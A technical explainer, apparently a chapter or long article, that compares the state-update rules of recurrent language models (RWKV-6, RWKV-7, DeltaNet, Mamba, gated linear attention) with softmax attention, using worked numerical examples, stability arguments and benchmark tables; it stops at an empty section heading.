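To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, Peng and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter RWKV-6 on the Pile and compared it with models of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. RWKV-6 averaged 50.7 per cent on twelve English tests, compared with 47.7 for RWKV-4, 47.9 for the transformer Pythia and 50.1 for Mamba, a recurrent model from another family. The comparison did not include RWKV-5, so the gap between RWKV-4 and RWKV-6 reflects the changes made in both RWKV-5 and RWKV-6. The larger Eagle (RWKV-5) and Finch (RWKV-6) models, which share a training corpus, give an idea of what RWKV-6 added. On nine English tests, Finch led Eagle by 0.5 points at about 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.5 points at 3 billion.

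Most of that gain probably comes from the decay. When Peng and colleagues removed the text-dependence from all the token shifts in a small six-layer Finch, its loss on held-out text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose only from 2.91 to 2.926, or about half a per cent. Keeping the text-dependence in the decay's token shift alone gave 2.923. RWKV-7 went back to the fixed token shift because its designers judged that the improvement was not worth the slower training and inference.

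RWKV-6's state can grow very large, a problem it inherited from linear attention. The model adds each new key at full strength, even when it has just erased very little. If a column has a decay factor w_t of 0.999 and receives 1 at every token, it levels off at 1,000. Peng and colleagues later inspected the 1.5-billion-parameter models and found entries in the thousands in the states of RWKV-5 and RWKV-6. An experimental revision, RWKV-6c, multiplied each key by 1 − w_t before storing it, so the model never wrote more than it erased. The same column would then level off at 1. The developers found this worked well but trained no full models with it.

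### The delta rule

Neither kind of decay can remove a single stored item, because decay acts on whole columns and an item is usually spread across many of them. The delta rule can. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought it into linear attention in 2021 under the name DeltaNet, and the rule itself goes back to an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It treats the state as a small model that should return v_t when given k_t. The error of that small model is

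    L = ½ ‖S k_t − v_t‖²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate a, the standard way of training any neural network, moves S against the slope of L:

    S_t = S_{t−1} − a (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ
        = S_{t−1} (I − a k_t k_tᵀ) + a v_t k_tᵀ

The layer reads the value that the state currently returns for the key, subtracts a share a of it, and adds the same share of the new value v_t. If the key has length 1 and a is 1, the state then returns exactly v_t for that key.

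An example with two channels shows the difference from decay. The state holds the value 3 under the key (1, 1)/√2 and the value 5 under the key (1, −1)/√2, so it equals 3 × (1, 1)/√2 + 5 × (1, −1)/√2 = (8, −2)/√2. The keys are at right angles, so each value can be read back exactly. The text then changes the first value from 3 to 7.

| Update | New state, times √2 | Read with first key | Read with second key |
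|---|---|---|---|
| Add 7, erase nothing | (15, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| Delta rule with a = 1 | (12, 2) | 7 | 5 |
| Halve everything, then add 7 | (11, 6) | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Erase channel 1, then add 7 | (7, 5) | 6 | 1 |
| Erase everything, then add 7 | (7, 7) | 7 | 0 |

Of these updates, only the delta rule returns 7 and 5. No choice of decay factors can do so. If channel 1 keeps a fraction p of its content and channel 2 keeps a fraction q, the two reads are 7 + 4p − q and 4p + q. The first read is 7 only when q = 4p, which makes the second read 2q. Since q cannot exceed 1, the second read is then at most 2 instead of 5.

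Decay would be enough if each key had its own channel. With keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), erasing channel 1 removes one item and leaves the other intact. The delta rule does the same for keys in any direction, provided they are at right angles to each other. When keys overlap, writing under one still changes the value read under the other. The earlier example stored 10 under (1, 0) and then 20 under (0.6, 0.8). Plain addition returned 22 for the first key and 26 for the second. The delta rule returns 18.4 and 20, so the newer item is exact but the older one is still far from 10.

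### The RWKV-7 update

The example assumes that nothing decays and that the old value goes completely. RWKV-7 combines the delta rule with RWKV-6's decay and makes each part adjustable:

    S_t = S_{t−1} (diag(w_t) − κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ) + v_t k̃_tᵀ

All the quantities in it come from the token-shifted input, partly through low-rank networks like those of RWKV-6. Both keys start from the same vector k_t = W_k x̃_t:

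    κ̂_t = (ξ ⊙ k_t) / ‖ξ ⊙ k_t‖
    k̃_t = k_t ⊙ (1 − α + α ⊙ a_t)
    w_t  = exp(−e^(−0.5) σ(d_t))

**Decay, w_t.** The new formula keeps every decay factor between 0.545 and 1, so decay can remove at most 45.5 per cent of a column at one token. Peng and colleagues set this floor to keep training stable and to allow fast, numerically safe GPU code, and they hope to lower it. Ten tokens in a row at the floor still reduce the old content to about 0.2 per cent.

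The **removal key, κ̂_t,** is the key whose stored value the layer looks up and erases. The learned vector ξ rescales the channels of k_t, with multipliers from about −5.3 to 9.4 in the released models, so a layer can erase in one direction and write in another. The layer then divides the result by its length, which gives the removal key a length of 1. Because the removal key enters the update twice, a key of length 2 would subtract four times the stored content and turn a stored 3 into −9.

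The **in-context learning rate**, a_t, gets its name from reading the delta rule as gradient descent, with a as the step size. DeltaNet uses one number for a, while RWKV-7 computes a number between 0 and 1 for each key channel at each token. The layer retrieves S κ̂_t and subtracts it from each column in proportion to that column's a and κ̂. With equal rates this is the ordinary delta rule, and unequal rates make the update less precise. In the example, rates of (1, 0) remove the old value from column 1 only, so reading with the first key then returns 1.5 instead of 3, and reading with the second returns 3.5 instead of 5. In return, the layer can change its state in more ways, such as copying one column into another, which affects what the state can compute.

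The **replacement key, k̃_t,** is the key for the new value. The learned vector α sets how closely the strength of writing follows the strength of erasing. In the example with all decay factors at 0.9 and all rates at 0.8, decay reduces the old value from 3 to 2.7, and removal subtracts another 2.4, leaving 0.3. With α at 0, the layer writes the new value at full strength, and reading with the first key returns 7.3. With α at 1, it writes the new value at only 80 per cent strength, and the result is 5.9. Reading with the second key returns 4.5 in both cases. Early versions of RWKV-7 tied writing to erasing, as RWKV-6c had done, but Peng and colleagues found that the model did best when it learned the balance.

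From the second layer on, a gate also blends each layer's own value v_t with the first layer's. This idea comes from transformer research, where it lowered the final loss.

The layer updates each head's state by scaling its columns, retrieving one vector, and adding two outer products, each of which takes about 4,096 multiplications. This avoids computing the product of two 64 × 64 matrices in the update formula, which would take about 262,000 multiplications per head. The state is the same size in the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 as in the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, at 5.4 million numbers, so any improvement in recall comes from better use of the same space.

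### Reading the state, and channel-mixing

RWKV-7 updates its state before reading it, whereas the earlier versions read the old state and added the current token separately:

    p_t = LayerNorm(S_t r_t) + (r_t · (ρ ⊙ k̃_t)) v_t
    o_t = W_o (g_t ⊙ p_t)

The second term of p_t, the bonus, gives the current token extra weight according to how well its key matches its receptance, with a learned strength ρ for each channel. This extra weight bypasses the state, so the model can attend strongly to the current token without storing it strongly. Earlier versions computed the bonus inside the recurrence, and moving it out simplified the code.

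The gate g_t remains, but a low-rank network now produces it instead of a full matrix. Channel-mixing no longer has a receptance gate, and Peng and colleagues made up for the lost parameters by widening its hidden layer from 3.5 back to 4 times the model's width. Channel-mixing is now a transformer's feed-forward network with a token shift in front.

### Which changes matter

Peng and colleagues tested four of these choices by undoing them one at a time. They trained a six-layer model with 768 channels on 1.6 billion tokens, in texts of 512 tokens:

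| Model | Training loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Full RWKV-7 | 2.834 | 2.541 |
| One decay factor per head | 2.873 | 2.609 |
| One learning rate per head | 2.843 | 2.591 |
| Same key for removal and replacement | 2.840 | 2.560 |
| No bonus | 2.841 | 2.588 |

Separate decay factors for each channel matter most, followed by separate learning rates and the bonus, and the separate removal key contributes least. This supports RWKV's use of per-channel decay since its fourth version. Some other designs use a single factor per head because it is faster to compute.

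These runs use small models and short texts, so they provide little evidence about long documents, where old facts have more time to go out of date and precise erasing should be most useful. Every run also keeps some form of the delta rule, so the most interesting test, removing it entirely, is missing. The closest substitute is a comparison on the Pile, in which an RWKV-7 with 168 million parameters averaged 49.8 per cent on a set of English tests, against 49.2 for an RWKV-6 with 173 million. Those two models also differ in their channel-mixing and values.

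### Is the update stable?

At each token, RWKV-7 multiplies the state by the matrix A_t = diag(w_t) − κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ. An eigenvalue of A_t is the factor by which it stretches the state along a particular direction. If the same matrix acted at every step and had an eigenvalue of 1.01, content in that direction would grow about 5 × 10¹⁷ times over 4,096 tokens. Pure decay cannot cause this growth, because its eigenvalues are the decay factors, which are all below 1. RWKV-7 also subtracts the second term in A_t, so ruling out this growth requires a proof.

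The argument of Peng and colleagues starts by rescaling each channel by the square root of its learning rate. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and turns A_t into the symmetric matrix

    B_t = diag(w_t) − q_t q_tᵀ,   where q_t = √a_t ⊙ κ̂_t

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix lie between the smallest and largest values of sᵀ B_t s over all vectors s of length 1. Here that expression is

    Σ w_j s_j² − (q_t · s)²

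The sum is an average of the decay factors, so it lies between 0.545 and 1. The subtracted square cannot be negative, and it stays below 1 because κ̂_t has length 1 and every rate is below 1. The eigenvalues therefore lie above 0.545 − 1 = −0.455 and below 1, inside the range from −1 to 1.

At most one eigenvalue can be negative. A negative eigenvalue means the update reverses the sign of some content, which decay alone cannot do. A multiplier on the removal term would allow eigenvalues closer to −1, but the developers kept it at 1 in their language models because they had seen training become unstable.

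Bounded eigenvalues at each step do not guarantee a bounded state, because a different matrix acts at every token. The stability proof therefore assumes that the rates a_t stay constant over time. The rescaling at each step then cancels against the rescaling at the next, leaving a product of symmetric matrices, none of which can lengthen a vector. Any number of steps together can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of 1/√(smallest rate). If the rates change, the rescalings no longer cancel.

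A small example shows why the assumption is needed. Take two channels with no decay and two updates, one with removal key (0.5, 0.87) and rates (1, 0), the other with removal key (0.87, 0.5) and rates (0, 1). Each update has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 1, so repeating either one alone cannot make the state grow without limit. When the two alternate, they stretch one direction of the state by a factor of 1.23 per pair, or about eightfold after 20 tokens. With decay factors of 0.99, the stretch is still 1.21 per pair.

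Peng and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the proof but report no problems in practice. On ten books of at least 8,192 tokens, they found that the entries of RWKV-7's state stayed at ordinary sizes and did not grow as the text got longer.

RWKV-7 can fail on much longer texts. In *SANE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) fed up to 100 million tokens of mathematical text to a 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Near 20 million tokens, the overall size of its state passed 10¹⁹, and the computation then overflowed. Most entries in the state stayed small throughout, but a few hotspots appeared by about half a million tokens and kept growing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to repeated writes in the same directions and to amplification by the A_t matrices, and do not single out the changing learning rates.

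The size of the growth still suggests that those rates caused it. Twenty million writes of ordinary size could not add up to anything near 10¹⁹, so the matrices must have multiplied what was already there. With constant rates, the theorem would limit that multiplication to a fixed factor.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose passing the state through a tanh after every 16 tokens, which leaves small entries almost unchanged and caps large ones. With the best of the settings that did no measurable harm on short texts, the model averaged 35.6 per cent on eleven mathematics benchmarks after a prefix of 100 million tokens, compared with 43.6 per cent with no prefix. With a looser cap, the numbers stayed finite but accuracy fell to almost zero.

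## How do Mamba, gated linear attention and DeltaNet differ from RWKV?

Other research groups have built recurrent layers from much the same parts as RWKV, sometimes within months of it. Their state updates differ in only a few terms when written in the same notation. In the table below, S_t is the matrix state of one head with keys along the columns, w is a decay factor, and a_t and b_t are rates between 0 and 1 that control overwriting. Most rows follow a table by Peng and colleagues. *Gated DeltaNet-2*, by Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), gives the formulas for Kimi Delta Attention and for its own model, and the formula for Griffin comes from Zimerman and colleagues.

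| Model | State update | State | Decay factor | Erases under one key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | s_t = e^(−w) ⊙ s_{t−1} + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t | vectors | fixed, per channel | no |
| Griffin | s_t = w_t ⊙ s_{t−1} + √(1 − w_t²) ⊙ i_t ⊙ x_t | vector | from the text, per channel | no |
| RetNet | S_t = w S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | fixed, per head | no |
| RWKV-5 | S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w) + v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | fixed, per channel | no |
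| Mamba | S_t = E_t ⊙ S_{t−1} + (δ_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per entry | no |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = w_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per head | no |
| Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w_t) + v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per channel | no |
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_{t−1} (I − a_t k_t k_tᵀ) + a_t v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | none | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = w_t S_{t−1} (I − a_t k_t k_tᵀ) + a_t v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per head | yes |
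| Kimi Delta Attention | S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w_t) (I − a_t k_t k_tᵀ) + a_t v_t k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per channel | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w_t) (I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (i_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per channel | yes |
| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_{t−1} (diag(w_t) − κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ) + v_t k̃_tᵀ | matrix | from the text, per channel | yes |

In Griffin and Gated DeltaNet-2, i_t is a gate on the new content. In Mamba, E_t is a table of decay factors whose entry (i, j) is exp(−δ_i r_ij). The rate r_ij is learned and is the same for every text, while the layer computes the step size δ_i from the current token.

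Griffin, a 2024 design from Google DeepMind, has text-dependent decay like RWKV-6 but keeps only one number per channel. It multiplies new content by √(1 − a²), where a is the decay factor, to keep the state at a steady size. For example, a decay factor of 0.6 gives new content a weight of 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The 2024 xLSTM, from Hochreiter's group, has two kinds of cell. One holds a matrix and has a single forget gate per head, much like Mamba-2. The other holds a vector, and its gates depend on the previous state, so it has to train token by token.

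### RWKV-6 and gated linear attention

RWKV-6 and the gated linear attention of Yang and colleagues share a row because they use the same state update. Given the same keys, values and decay factors, they would compute identical states for any text.

The layers differ in how they make those vectors and read the result. RWKV-6 applies its text-dependent token shift before it computes keys and values. The gated linear attention that Lindqvist and Orvieto test computes queries, keys and values first, then replaces each with a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, using the same weights for every text. Either method lets a single layer store a token under the one before it. RWKV-6 also adds its bonus for the current token when it reads, while gated linear attention returns only S_t q_t. Both then normalise the result and multiply it by a SiLU gate, but RWKV-6 computes this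 gate from a token-shifted input, while gated linear attention computes it from the current token alone.

A benchmark of RWKV-6 against gated linear attention would therefore mostly measure differences in these surrounding parts and in the channel-mixing half of the layer. To compare only the update rules, Lindqvist and Orvieto test each one in the same block.

### How state space models became linear attention

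Mamba looks like the odd one out in the table because it descends from signal processing. A state space model describes a system that changes continuously, with an input x, a state h and an output y:

    dh/dt = A h(t) + B x(t)
    y(t)  = C · h(t)

Text arrives in separate tokens, so the model needs a step size Δ, the amount of time that one token takes up. Mamba and Mamba-2 then use the update

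    h_t = e^(ΔA) h_{t−1} + Δ B x_t

The step size controls both how much of the state Mamba keeps and how strongly it writes the input. If A is −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the state and writes the input at a tenth of its strength, while a step of 1 keeps 37 per cent and writes the input at full strength.

S4, a 2022 model, used the same A, B, C and Δ for every text, which made the layer a convolution and so easy to train in parallel. Gu and Dao's Mamba, from 2023, computed Δ, B and C from the current token. Akyürek and colleagues note that such models lose the convolutional form, which makes efficient training harder, so Mamba used a parallel scan instead. According to *Mamba-3*, A also became simpler, going from a structured matrix of complex numbers in S4 to a diagonal matrix of real numbers in Mamba, and then to a single number per head in Mamba-2.

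That last simplification exposes the link with attention. The channels of a Mamba-2 head share the same B_t and C_t, and each has its own input. Stacking their small states as the rows of a matrix, and absorbing Δ into B, gives

    S_t = w_t S_{t−1} + x_t B_tᵀ
    y_t = S_t C_t

With B_t as the key, x_t as the value and C_t as the query, this is linear attention with a forget gate. Dao and Gu showed in 2024 that the correspondence holds for a large class of state space models and called it state space duality.

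State space models had decay built in, since e^(ΔA) is a decay factor whenever A is negative, but Mamba's scan made poor use of the matrix multiplication hardware in graphics processors. Linear attention consisted of matrix multiplications but had no decay, which its developers added in stages. *Mamba-3* places RetNet, with its one constant decay factor per head, between plain linear attention and Mamba-2. (RetNet also rotates its state by a constant angle, which the table omits.) RWKV's developers reached the same formula starting from the Attention Free Transformer. Akyürek and colleagues point out that even RWKV-4 splits into two state space models, one for its numerator and one for its denominator.

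### One decay factor per head or per channel

Mamba-2 uses one factor per head because a single number can move outside the dot product. The output at token t is

    y_t = Σ (w_{i+1} × ... × w_t) (q_t · k_i) v_i

so a graphics processor can compute all the dot products of a chunk of text in one matrix multiplication and then multiply them by a table of decays. With one factor per channel, the decay sits inside the dot product and weights each channel differently.

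Within a chunk, the layer can avoid this problem by multiplying each query by the decay accumulated up to its position and dividing each key by the decay accumulated up to its own. Ordinary dot products then give the right result. But with a decay factor of 0.1, a channel's accumulated decay reaches 10⁻⁶⁴ after 64 tokens, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. At RWKV-7's minimum factor of 0.545, it would be about 10⁻¹⁷, which fits easily.

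Whether the extra flexibility is worth it depends on the test. One factor per head did the most harm in the tests of RWKV-7's design choices, but those used texts of only 512 tokens, where forgetting too much costs little. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with states of equal size to reproduce 4,096 random tokens:

| Update rule | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 91% |
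| DeltaNet | 90% |
| Gated DeltaNet (decay per head) | 88% |
| Gated linear attention, decay per head | 84% |
| Gated linear attention, decay per channel | 67% |
| Kimi Delta Attention (decay per channel) | 49% |

Copying a long passage requires decay factors very close to 1, since even a factor of 0.999 leaves under 2 per cent of what was stored after 4,096 tokens. In the per-channel models, many channels never learned factors that close to 1. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models of 1.3 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet found a number hidden in about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler 98 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for Kimi Delta Attention, although Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat it on several other retrieval tests. Per-channel decay probably helps with ordinary prediction but makes long retention harder to learn.

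### Three ways to combine decay with erasing

Gated DeltaNet adds one decay factor per head to DeltaNet's delta rule. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which uses one factor per channel. KDA is the same as Gated DeltaNet when all its channels share the same factor (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

KDA and RWKV-7 look almost alike in the table, but the brackets matter. KDA fades the state first and then removes part of what the faded state returns, so the two effects multiply. RWKV-7 looks up the old value before any fading, so they subtract. With a decay factor of 0.9 in every channel and an erasing rate of a in every channel, the share of the old value that survives under the current key is

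    KDA:     0.9 × (1 − a)
    RWKV-7:  0.9 − a

At an erasing rate of 0.8, KDA keeps 18 per cent and RWKV-7 keeps 10. As the rate approaches 1, KDA's share falls to zero and RWKV-7's falls to −10 per cent, leaving a small residue with its sign reversed. This sign reversal is why an RWKV-7 update can have one negative eigenvalue. KDA and Gated DeltaNet can have one only in variants that allow the erasing rate to exceed 1.

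The models also differ in whether they control erasing and writing separately. Gated DeltaNet and KDA use the same number a_t for both, so they cannot add a second value under a key without removing part of the first. RWKV-7 partly separates the two through its learned vector α. Gated DeltaNet-2 separates them fully, with one gate over the key channels for erasing and another over the value channels for writing.

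RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet-2 both erase at a separate rate for each key channel, but they apply the rates at different points. RWKV-7 looks up the old value with the whole removal key, then uses the rates to scale how much it subtracts from each column. Gated DeltaNet-2 scales the lookup key by the rates, then subtracts the result along the whole key. Suppose the earlier state, which held 3 under (1, 1)/√2 and 5 under (1, −1)/√2, is erased under the first key with rates of 1 and 0 and no decay. As before, RWKV-7 leaves 1.5 and 3.5, whereas Gated DeltaNet-2 leaves −1 and 5. Gated DeltaNet-2's erasure cannot damage a value whose key is at right angles to the current one, but uneven rates can make it remove too much or too little.

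Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a model without the delta rule, an experiment missing from the RWKV-7 paper. This control kept per-channel decay, both gates and the same number of parameters, so its state update is that of RWKV-6 with a gate on the value. It was only slightly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 16.3 on Wikipedia articles against 15.9 for the full model. It was much worse at retrieving a long random identifier hidden in about 2,000 tokens of prose, with an accuracy of 72 per cent against 90 per cent. This is good evidence that targeted erasing helps recall, at least in a close relative of RWKV-7.

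All of these rules erase in a direction that depends on the key they are writing. Suppose a text has stored "Anna" under "flat 3" and later reports that Anna has moved to flat 5. Writing under "flat 5" leaves the entry for flat 3 unchanged. To handle such cases, *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) proposes separate addresses for erasing and writing. RWKV-7's removal key is a small step towards this, but it is a fixed rescaling of the same vector that produces the writing key, so the layer cannot choose the two independently.

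### Mamba-3

The newest model in the state space line, Mamba-3 (2026), does not use the delta rule. It changes Mamba-2 in three other ways.

At each step, Mamba-3 adds to its state a blend of the current token's key-value product and the previous token's, in proportions computed from the text. This resembles RWKV's token shift, but token shift blends the inputs before the layer makes a key, while Mamba-3 blends the outer products themselves. The blend and learned offsets on keys and queries together made the usual short convolution unnecessary. In a model with 440 million parameters, perplexity was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it.

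Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of numbers in the state by an angle that depends on the text. A half-turn flips the signs of both numbers, so the layer can track whether the input so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on this task.

The remaining change uses processor time that would otherwise be idle. During generation, a Mamba layer performs about 2.5 arithmetic operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, while an Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 in matrix multiplication, so the processor mostly waits for data. One variant of Mamba-3 therefore writes four key-value pairs per token and reads with four queries, without enlarging the state. A generation step took 0.179 milliseconds with this variant, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary Mamba-3 and 0.203 for Mamba-2.

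At 1.5 billion parameters, this variant averaged 57.6 per cent on a set of language tests, against 56.4 for the ordinary Mamba-3, 55.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 55.7 for Mamba-2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the same designs on the same collection of web text, also for 100 billion tokens, and got a different ranking. The ordinary Mamba-3 scored 51.4, below both Gated DeltaNet (52.1) and Mamba-2 (51.8), and their own Gated DeltaNet-2 came first with 53.1. The two teams used different model sizes, text lengths and test sets, and these differences are evidently enough to reverse a lead of half a point. In both papers, the team's own design scored highest.

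Neither of these comparisons includes RWKV. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (October 2026) also omits it, testing its new model against Gated DeltaNet, KDA, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2. RWKV-7's formula is closest to those of KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2, but ranking it against them would require a run with matched data, state size and surrounding layers.

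## How does reading a state differ from softmax attention?

The update rules compared so far write to the state in different ways, but every model with a matrix state reads it by multiplying it by a query. Softmax attention instead applies the query to a separate record of each past token. This difference affects when a model selects information and how precisely it can do so.

### Selecting at write time or at read time

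Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, compare a recurrent model to a driver who passes dozens of cars. If someone later asks how many were red, the driver probably cannot say, but could easily have counted them if asked beforehand. A recurrent model likewise has to fit each token into its state as the token arrives, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every token and selects among the records when the question comes.

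Recurrent models also select information at read time, since the query determines what comes out of the state, but the query can only retrieve what earlier updates left there. Transformers also fix some information at write time, because a token's key and value never change once the model has computed them. If the value leaves out a detail, no later query can recover it from that token's key and value. A transformer does, however, postpone the choice among these key-value records until read time.

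Earlier text can still influence what a recurrent model writes to its state. Suppose a prompt begins with an instruction to count red cars. As Park and Yang point out, a linear recurrent model needs at least two layers to act on the instruction, because a layer's gates do not depend on its state. An LSTM can do it in one. Trained models may not use this ability well, and pretrained ones mostly respond only to cues that repeat the exact words of what they should keep.

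Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied how the order of a prompt affects its difficulty for a recurrent model. If the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?" comes before a long article on Galileo, the model has to keep one fact. If it comes after, the model has to keep every fact that someone might ask about. They reduced this to the standard problem of deciding whether two lists share an item. A program that reads from left to right has to remember the whole first list before it sees the second, so it needs less memory when the shorter list comes first. Their recurrent models were more accurate with the shorter list first, and the gap tended to be larger for models with smaller states.

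One remedy is to put the document and the question into the prompt twice, so that the model rereads the document with the question already in its state. This raised the scores of 16 recurrent models by an average of 11 points over six tasks. The fixed state explains only part of that gain, because two transformers in the same comparison gained 9 and 10 points, while recurrent models with the same size and training data gained 11 to 13. Transformers probably benefit because they compute the keys and values for the second copy after reading the question.

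*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) measured how much state a model needs when it reads the data before it reads what the question will be about. Its Gated DeltaNet models read 16 input-output examples for each of one or more random 8 × 8 matrices, then a few examples that indicate which matrix applies next, and then an input to multiply by that matrix. A state of about 3,000 numbers was enough for one matrix, but a model needed about 3 million to reach the same error with three, because it had to keep all three accurately until the later examples indicated which one to use.

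Re-reading the 16 relevant examples removed much of this disadvantage. A re-reading model with a state of 111,000 numbers made smaller errors than a single-pass model with a state of 3.1 million. The re-reading model was trained with labels for which examples to re-read. Another version learned which ones to re-read from its own write strengths, and its error was larger but still under a third of the median for single-pass models. Re-reading requires keeping the raw text, which grows with length, although a token's ID takes up far less space than its keys and values. Re-reading also changes the memory, as Pari and colleagues note. A recurrent model writes to its state again when it revisits a token, whereas attention reads the past without altering it.

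### How sharply a read can pick out one record

In the earlier example of interference, with 10 stored under the key (1, 0) and 20 under (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) scored 1 with the first key and 0.6 with the second, so a plain linear read returned 22. A normalised linear read, such as the one Katharopoulos and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the scores and returns 22 / 1.6 = 13.75. Softmax, without its division by √d, returns 14.01, which is slightly worse. It does better when the query gets longer:

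| Query | Plain linear read | Normalised linear read | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 22 | 13.75 | 14.01 |
| (5, 0) | 110 | 13.75 | 11.19 |
| (10, 0) | 220 | 13.75 | 10.18 |
| (20, 0) | 440 | 13.75 | 10.00 |

Suppose a query scores 1 against one stored key and 0.6 against another. Multiplying the query by c multiplies both scores by c. In a linear read, the ratio of the two weights stays at 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, so the output is scaled by c or, with normalisation, unchanged. With softmax, the ratio of the weights is e^(0.4c), which is about 1.5 for c = 1 and 55 for c = 10. A transformer can therefore learn to produce a long query when it needs to retrieve one record and a short one when it needs a blend.

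From version 5 on, RWKV normalises each head's output, so the length of the receptance vector doesn't affect the read. In RWKV-7, that length affects only the bonus term, so a longer receptance vector gives more weight to the current token but doesn't make the read more selective among past tokens.

Han, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, proved a general version of this. With normalised linear attention, some different queries always produce identical weights, while softmax gives different queries different weights as long as the keys are varied enough. They then imposed the same defect on a small image classifier with softmax attention by removing its queries' lengths and negative entries. Accuracy fell from 72.2 to 70.6 per cent. The loss is modest, but classifying images needs less exact retrieval than answering questions about a document.

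A linear read can isolate one stored value if the query is at right angles to every other key. The query (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the second key, so its scores are 1 and 0 and the plain read returns exactly 10, the first value. However, the layer would have to produce this query without a list of the keys in its state, and no such query exists once the other keys span every direction.

### Interference between keys

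As Schlag and colleagues pointed out, a head with 64 key channels has room for at most 64 keys at right angles to each other. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) describes a rule for keys that do not start out at right angles, which writes only along the part of a new key that is at right angles to the earlier keys. In the example, that part of (0.6, 0.8) is (0, 0.8). Reading with the second key before the write returns 6, so the rule adds 14, and the state becomes (10, 17.5). The two keys then return exactly 10 and 20, where the delta rule returned 18.4 and 20.

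With 24 pairs in a head of 32 channels, this rule recalled everything and DeltaNet recalled 1 per cent. The set-up may partly explain DeltaNet's surprisingly low score, since the model copied 90 per cent of 4,096 random tokens in tests by Lindqvist and Orvieto. No rule of this kind can avoid interference when such a head stores more than 32 pairs.

Keys that point in random directions interfere well before that. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculated the noise in a read relative to the signal, both measured by their squared size, when the query equals one of N random keys with d channels:

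    linear read:  noise / signal ≈ N / d
    softmax:      noise / signal ≈ N / e^(2(√d − 1))

With 64 channels, a linear read has 10 per cent noise after about 6 pairs and as much noise as signal after 64. Softmax divides the weight of each non-matching pair by e^14, or about 1.2 million, so 100,000 pairs produce about 8 per cent noise. To keep the noise constant as the number of pairs, N, grows, a linear head needs channels in proportion to N, while softmax needs them only in proportion to the square of log N.

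These figures assume unrelated keys. In real text, the keys for Anna's and Ben's flight times may be quite similar, which makes both kinds of read harder. A noisy read can still give the right answer, since the model only has to distinguish the correct value from the other candidates. A trained layer with many heads can recall thousands of pairs.

Adding a record to a transformer's cache leaves the old ones unchanged. The disadvantage is that outdated records stay there. If a text describes a door as open and later as shut, the cache holds both descriptions, and every later read has to favour the newer one.

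### Recency and position

The softmax attention formula ignores the order of past records, so swapping them leaves the output the same. Transformers therefore add a position signal, which lets attention favour the later report. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, and many later models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

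A recurrent model with decay needs no separate position signal, and Peng and colleagues describe RWKV-7's gating as an "implicit positional encoding". Suppose two tokens have the same key, one 10 tokens back and one 100 tokens back, and the decay factor is 0.99 in every channel. The newer token keeps 90 per cent of its original weight and the older one 37 per cent, so a read weights the newer token about 2.5 times as heavily. This helps in the door example but is a handicap when the answer is in the first paragraph of a long contract.

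Favouring nearby content is a sensible default, even in images. When Han and colleagues hid the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around each position from one of their linear-attention image classifiers, accuracy fell from 70 to 58 per cent, whereas hiding nine random positions made no difference.

Decay factors close to 1 reduce the preference for recent tokens but let old and new content pile up. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) argues that the memory of these models always suffers from either exponential fading or "over-smoothing", in which the stored representations become too alike. It proposes fixing the decay factor at 1 in one state channel, which then keeps everything, and at 0 in another, which then holds only the current token. In associative recall tests, adding layers made an ordinary Mamba worse but could improve one with a channel fixed at 0.

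Models can also favour recent text without any decay. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy, DeltaNet and its two gated relatives copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Each delta-rule write removes part of what is stored under overlapping keys, so the oldest items lose the most. Plain linear attention and gated linear attention with per-channel decay copied the first tokens slightly more accurately. Training can thus offset the initial recency bias of decay, at least on a task that rewards remembering everything.

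### The implicit attention matrix

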